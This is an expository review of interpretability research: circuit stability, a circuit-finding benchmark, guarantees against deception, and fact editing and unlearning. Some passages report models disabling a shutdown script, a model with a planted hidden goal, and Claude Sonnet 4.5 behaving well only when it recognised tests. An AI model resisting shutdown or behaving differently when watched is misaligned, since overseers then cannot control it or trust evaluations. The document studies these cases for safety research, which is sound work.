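When exact patching effects were measured in GPT-2 small, one pair of prompts at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

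Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is accurate enough for an edge far above the cutoff for inclusion, but an edge close to the cutoff can be included with one sample of prompts and excluded with another.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers used bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search again on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have that score if they shared about 72 edges. Agreement was higher, at about 0.8, when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated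 new ones. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and repeats fill the remaining places.

Changing the search settings had larger effects. In a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions, some settings gave Mary-and-John circuits that shared only 7% of their edges with a typical one. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The bootstrap circuits still disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average. Much of the measured instability is therefore among circuits that match the model too poorly to be accepted.

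Méloux and colleagues say that different circuits might appear because the network has several that work equally well, in which case no amount of data would be enough to single one out. Another possible cause is a small sample or a poor gradient estimate, both of which can be improved. They recommend reporting the bootstrap agreement with every circuit, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges would share about 89.

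This check is sensible and takes little compute, but it measures repeatability, not correctness. A search that uses only noising may look perfectly stable because it will miss duplicates like B in the toy network on every sample.

### A benchmark for circuit searches

Researchers have usually tested new search methods on tasks and metrics they chose themselves. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the prompts, the replacement values and the scores so that results can be compared.

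The benchmark has four tasks: Mary-and-John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the Mary-and-John prompts right but only 3% of the science questions, so it has no working mechanism for the science questions that a circuit could explain.

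Every circuit faces the same test. Its complement takes activations from a paired prompt, and its faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and m(nothing) is its value with every component replaced. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full network. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

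- The performance ratio is the average of f over circuit size. Higher is better.
- The distance from the model is the average of |1 − f|. Zero is best.

If f is 0.5 for half of the size range and 1.5 for the other half, the performance ratio is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but the distance is 0.5. The ratio is meant for finding components that help the model do the task, while the distance is meant for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the effects of components that make it perform worse. Arora, Acharya and colleagues' average of 5.6 is a performance ratio. The same circuits' average distance from the model would be at least 4.6.

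Circuits with at least a fifth of the network's edges account for 80% of the score on both measures. Both use a single state of the complement for each prompt. They measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes but don't test completeness.

The table shows the distance from the model for some of the methods.

| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Harder science questions, Llama |
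|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged along a path between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learning which edges to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Too much memory |

Averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs gave the best results overall on both measures. Methods that select whole heads and MLPs did worse, probably because including one component means including all its outgoing edges.

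Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that it measures each edge's true effect and the gradient methods only estimate it. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because the gradient methods also score edges one at a time.

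On the benchmark, circuits found with activations from paired prompts outperform those found with means or optimal constants. The benchmark also uses paired prompts to test circuits, so this result is not evidence that they are better in general.

The benchmark includes one model whose circuit for the Mary-and-John task is known, because the researchers trained it to contain that circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one in this model, where guessing would give 50%. The best method, which averages gradients along a path between internal activations, scored 81%. Exact patching scored 28%, lower than the random ranking's 44%.

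### Finding a variable

The benchmark's second track tests whether a particular part of an activation stores a particular quantity, such as whether to carry a one when adding. Suppose a model is adding 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and a researcher replaces the proposed carry signal with its value from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If she has found the right signal, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. This is a demanding prediction, because damaging the model at random would hardly ever produce exactly 32.

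For the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, the best method matched the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer. That method uses the hypothesis to learn directions in activation space. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train without any hypothesis about the task, were no better than ordinary neurons across the whole track.

### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Two strategies worked especially well for finding circuits: combining the scores of several methods, and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both reduce variance, so their success suggests that noisy estimates were limiting the earlier searches. Methods that could learn nonlinear features made substantial gains in locating variables.

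A good average score across circuit sizes and prompts can hide a poor score at the size a researcher wants to study. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports scores for Mary-and-John circuits with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges. A search on ordinary two-person prompts found one such circuit, whose faithfulness was only 0.07 on those same prompts and −0.62 on prompts that mentioned a third person.

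## Which uses of interpretability need a full account?

How completely researchers need to understand a network depends on what they want to do with it. A developer who says that a language model will never deliberately deceive its users is making a claim about every part of the model, because one overlooked mechanism could make it false. But if she wants the model to stop flattering people, she only needs to find one component that reduces the flattery when she adjusts it, which she can check by experiment.

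### Saying that a model will never do something

The best-known argument for a full account comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons, and explained why this matters for safety. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. A network's computations consist of features and the circuits that connect them. If the network can deliberately deceive people, some circuit made of features does it.
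2. Researchers can find a method that lists all the features.
3. They can work out what each feature represents and which circuits it takes part in.
4. If none of those circuits could produce deliberate deception, the network won't deliberately deceive anyone.

The list of features has to be complete because the last step has to cover every circuit. If researchers have checked 99% of the features and found nothing wrong, a deceptive circuit could still use the other 1%. A complete list would also help with dangers nobody has thought of, since someone reading every feature might notice a problem she wasn't looking for.

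Under superposition, neurons don't each stand for one feature, so researchers can't list a network's features by listing its neurons. They also can't find features one at a time by removing each feature's direction once they have identified it, because the directions overlap and removing one distorts the others.

Elhage and colleagues claim only that a complete list would be a significant step towards such guarantees. They add in a footnote that the absence of a "deception" feature is the wrong thing to look for. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. A better claim would be that its deception features play no part in certain circuits. Establishing that requires checking connections as well as features, and a million features have about 500 billion pairs.

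The account also has to hold for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. In the toy models, features that often occur together tend to have directions that don't overlap, so it might be easier to understand a network on one narrow kind of text at a time. Elhage and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to support claims about safety.

### Could anyone complete the list?

The first step assumes that a network explicitly represents whatever it systematically does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that knowledge can also be tacit, present in how a system behaves without any part of the system representing it. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, but nothing inside it represents the goal of reproducing. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many continuations favoured it. The program records the choice but may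 not store the reasons for it anywhere.

A language model could mislead people in a similar way. If it tends to agree with the user, leave out bad news and sound more certain than it should, these habits could together amount to systematic deception, even though each looks harmless. A developer would presumably want to rule this out even if the deception isn't deliberate.

The second step assumes there is a definite list of features to find. It's unclear whether "dog" is one feature or a group of features for different breeds. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a large dictionary might list nine combinations, such as "red circle". With ten properties of ten values each, the choice is between 100 features and ten billion combinations. Both lists cover everything, so we can't tell from completeness alone which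 one the network uses. This problem may come from dictionaries rather than networks, since parameter decomposition showed little of this splitting.

The third step is difficult because a label can leave out what a feature does. Researchers usually label features by looking at the text that activates them most strongly. The label "Arabic" doesn't show whether the model recognises only the alphabet or also the grammar. Other features might track an internal procedure, like a counter in a computer program, and correspond to nothing in the text. Even a correct list could be too long to use. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

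These objections don't cast doubt on the features that researchers have already found. They also don't rule out "never" claims, because a proof can bound the effects of parts of a network that nobody understands, as Gross and colleagues did for small transformers. A guarantee therefore has to account for every part but doesn't have to explain each one. So far, researchers can produce such guarantees only for very small networks.

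### When part of the model is enough

Someone who wants to steer a model needs only one intervention that changes the behaviour without unacceptable side effects. Partial findings have also helped people design better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by Christopher Potts, gives the example of induction heads, whose discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

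Debugging sometimes requires no knowledge of components. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Confusion may not explain the behaviour in other models, since a different group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

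Auditing a model means searching it for problems. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. If auditors find a hidden goal and confirm it, they don't need a list of everything else in the model. But if they find nothing, the value of the result depends on how often their methods miss a goal that is there.

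Suppose auditors find nine out of ten hidden goals and never raise a false alarm. If 10% of models have a hidden goal, a clean audit lowers the probability that a particular model has one from 10% to about 1.1%, which is useful but not a guarantee. Researchers would also have to estimate the nine-in-ten rate from goals they had planted, which may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the auditors received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a few of the successful methods were essentially text searches.

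Monitoring often uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and flags, for example, a statement that is likely false. Developers can measure the probe's error rate without knowing what else the activations contain. But if they also train the model to avoid being flagged, the training may hide the signal from the probe without removing the behaviour.

Goodfire describes a similar problem in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Suppose the training data teach a model both maths and pirate speech, but the developer wants only the maths. She could find the feature for pirate speech and remove its direction from every training update. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. So although one direction can be enough to steer a finished model, preventing a model from learning a behaviour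 may require control over every way it could represent that behaviour.

Goodfire reports better results when a probe on a frozen copy of the model supplies the reward in training. Training can change what the model writes but not how the frozen copy represents that text. In Goodfire's experiments, this method reduced false statements and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging evidence that a partial method can withstand some training pressure, but the essay describes the results only briefly, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in them.

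### A model that recognised its tests

DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic used steering to investigate the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it took the most ethical action when it classified a situation as a test.

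To find out whether this explained the result, a team led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with a particular idea, in this case "this is a test". When they subtracted the vector from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This is good evidence that the 0% score was unreliable, and it didn't require listing every component involved in recognising tests or showing that the researchers' direction was the only one that would work.

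The figure of 8% is less certain. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate might be higher if none remained. The figure might also be too high. The DeepMind team points out that the vector could contain ideas related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers should check for it. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would at least show whether any disturbance that large raises the rate. The team also considers today's alignment tests highly contrived.

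In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods, because steering worked better than more complex techniques. Sparse autoencoders did not outperform steering, although researchers had hoped these would find cleaner directions for ideas like this one.

### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Nanda's team at DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now chooses tasks that bear on the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first and judges its work by the results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons for the change. Ambitious research, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments.

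The team's main evidence comes from its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had spent months reducing their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how useful a given reduction was. The team learned more from specific tasks. For instance, it had expected probes built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes between people it has learned facts about and people it hasn't.

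These results are a good reason to be sceptical of one method, but they can't show that a full account is impossible, and the team doesn't claim they do. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, summarises Nanda's view more strongly, writing that the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead".

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who notes that he isn't speaking for his team, defends the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from what it prints. He also argues that a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

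Gao's evidence is that circuits are becoming simpler. The 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their test is also slightly stricter, because it averages replacement values over the whole training distribution instead of over prompts for one task.

However, these circuits come from new models that the team trained to be easier to interpret. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the techniques to existing models, but that is still a prediction. He also says that randomly chosen neurons in the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits, and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of. So the research is progress towards a full account, but it does not yet support any claim that a model will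 never do something.

A commenter on Gao's post objects that getting even one perfectly reliable answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. Strong evidence would be easier to get than certainty, but the commenter has become less optimistic about that too, because of self-repair and heads that work against a behaviour.

Anthropic's research includes both kinds of work. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described resolving superposition as a foundation for the field's larger aims. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as part of the ambitious programme, though he thinks it gives up some rigour to work on the largest models. The DeepMind researchers describe Lindsey's team as exploring a question with whatever tools seem useful, then testing the findings on a practical task. Goodfire also takes a middle position, saying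 that developers can shape broad traits such as caution without fully understanding a model, but that its own longer-term plans require pushing interpretability as far as possible.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that judging interpretability by practical results will favour whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This matters most if the long-term goal is a guarantee. Subtracting a vector from Sonnet 4.5 exposed a problem with the model's tests, but many such successes wouldn't produce a list of everything the model can do.

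### Does finding a fact help researchers change it?

One practical benefit of interpretability would be knowing which part of a model to edit. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around two steps, locating a component and then using it to steer or improve the model.

Causal tracing is a common method for studying how a model recalls facts. It is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run is made by adding noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower". Popular editing methods use its results to choose which MLP layers to change.

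*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers identified by causal tracing were largely unrelated to the layers where edits worked best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that it had to be made at that location, that no other location would have worked better, or that edits work better where causal tracing finds a stronger effect.

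This is less surprising given that every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and no other layer favours any city. An editor could make layer 6 add 3 to "Rome" instead, or leave layer 6 alone and make layer 10 add 5 to "Rome". Both edits change the answer to "Rome", but only the first changes the layer that produced "Paris".

Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on how the prompt was worded, though the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model.

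*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that write by filling in hidden words rather than from left to right. In one, the effects measured by causal tracing had a correlation of 0.98 with the success of edits across layers. In the other, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where the traced effects were weak. Gradients and ablations agreed with causal tracing in both models, so the difference probably isn't due to an error peculiar to tracing.

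*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers, in a model that handles both images and text. Edits to the traced layers succeeded 95.2% of the time, against 94.8% for the last three. The traced layers did better on one detailed test of whether edits carried over to related questions (75.0 against 70.9), but worse on one detailed test of whether unrelated answers stayed the same (17.4 against 19.8).

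Knowing where information is stored may matter more for erasing it than for changing an answer. If a model must forget someone's email address, making it give a different answer isn't enough, because the address may still be in the weights and reappear in the model's answers after further training.

It's hard to test whether a method erases the right weights because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location themselves. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. They then tried to erase what the models had learned about three of the groups and keep what they had learned about the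 other three.

Precision was the probability that a method's changes would rank a randomly chosen storage weight above a randomly chosen other weight, so guessing would give 50%. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 51.5%, even though it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A simple method given information about where to look scored 91.5%.

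The high score is unsurprising and less important than the result after the models were trained again on other people's details. The method with the known location then leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, while two of the existing methods leaked a large share. For phone and driver's licence numbers, knowing the location gave no such advantage over the best existing method.

Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing. One of the methods they tested edits layers that earlier tracing had suggested, so its poor score is only indirect evidence about tracing. They also scattered the information at random over individual weights, and real facts may be stored differently. Still, the experiment shows that a method can suppress an answer almost perfectly without targeting the weights that store it.

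*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) supports the same distinction in ordinary models. Edits were more robust when they targeted the MLPs that look up a fact than when they targeted components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching. Those two methods measure effects on the output, so they can favour components that extract the fact after the model has looked it up. Editing only those components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components may still read it.

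Even when researchers edit the right location, they may damage knowledge the model should keep if that knowledge relies on the same structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models while holding the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms tested, unlearning the target information could do less damage to other information in models whose representations overlapped less.
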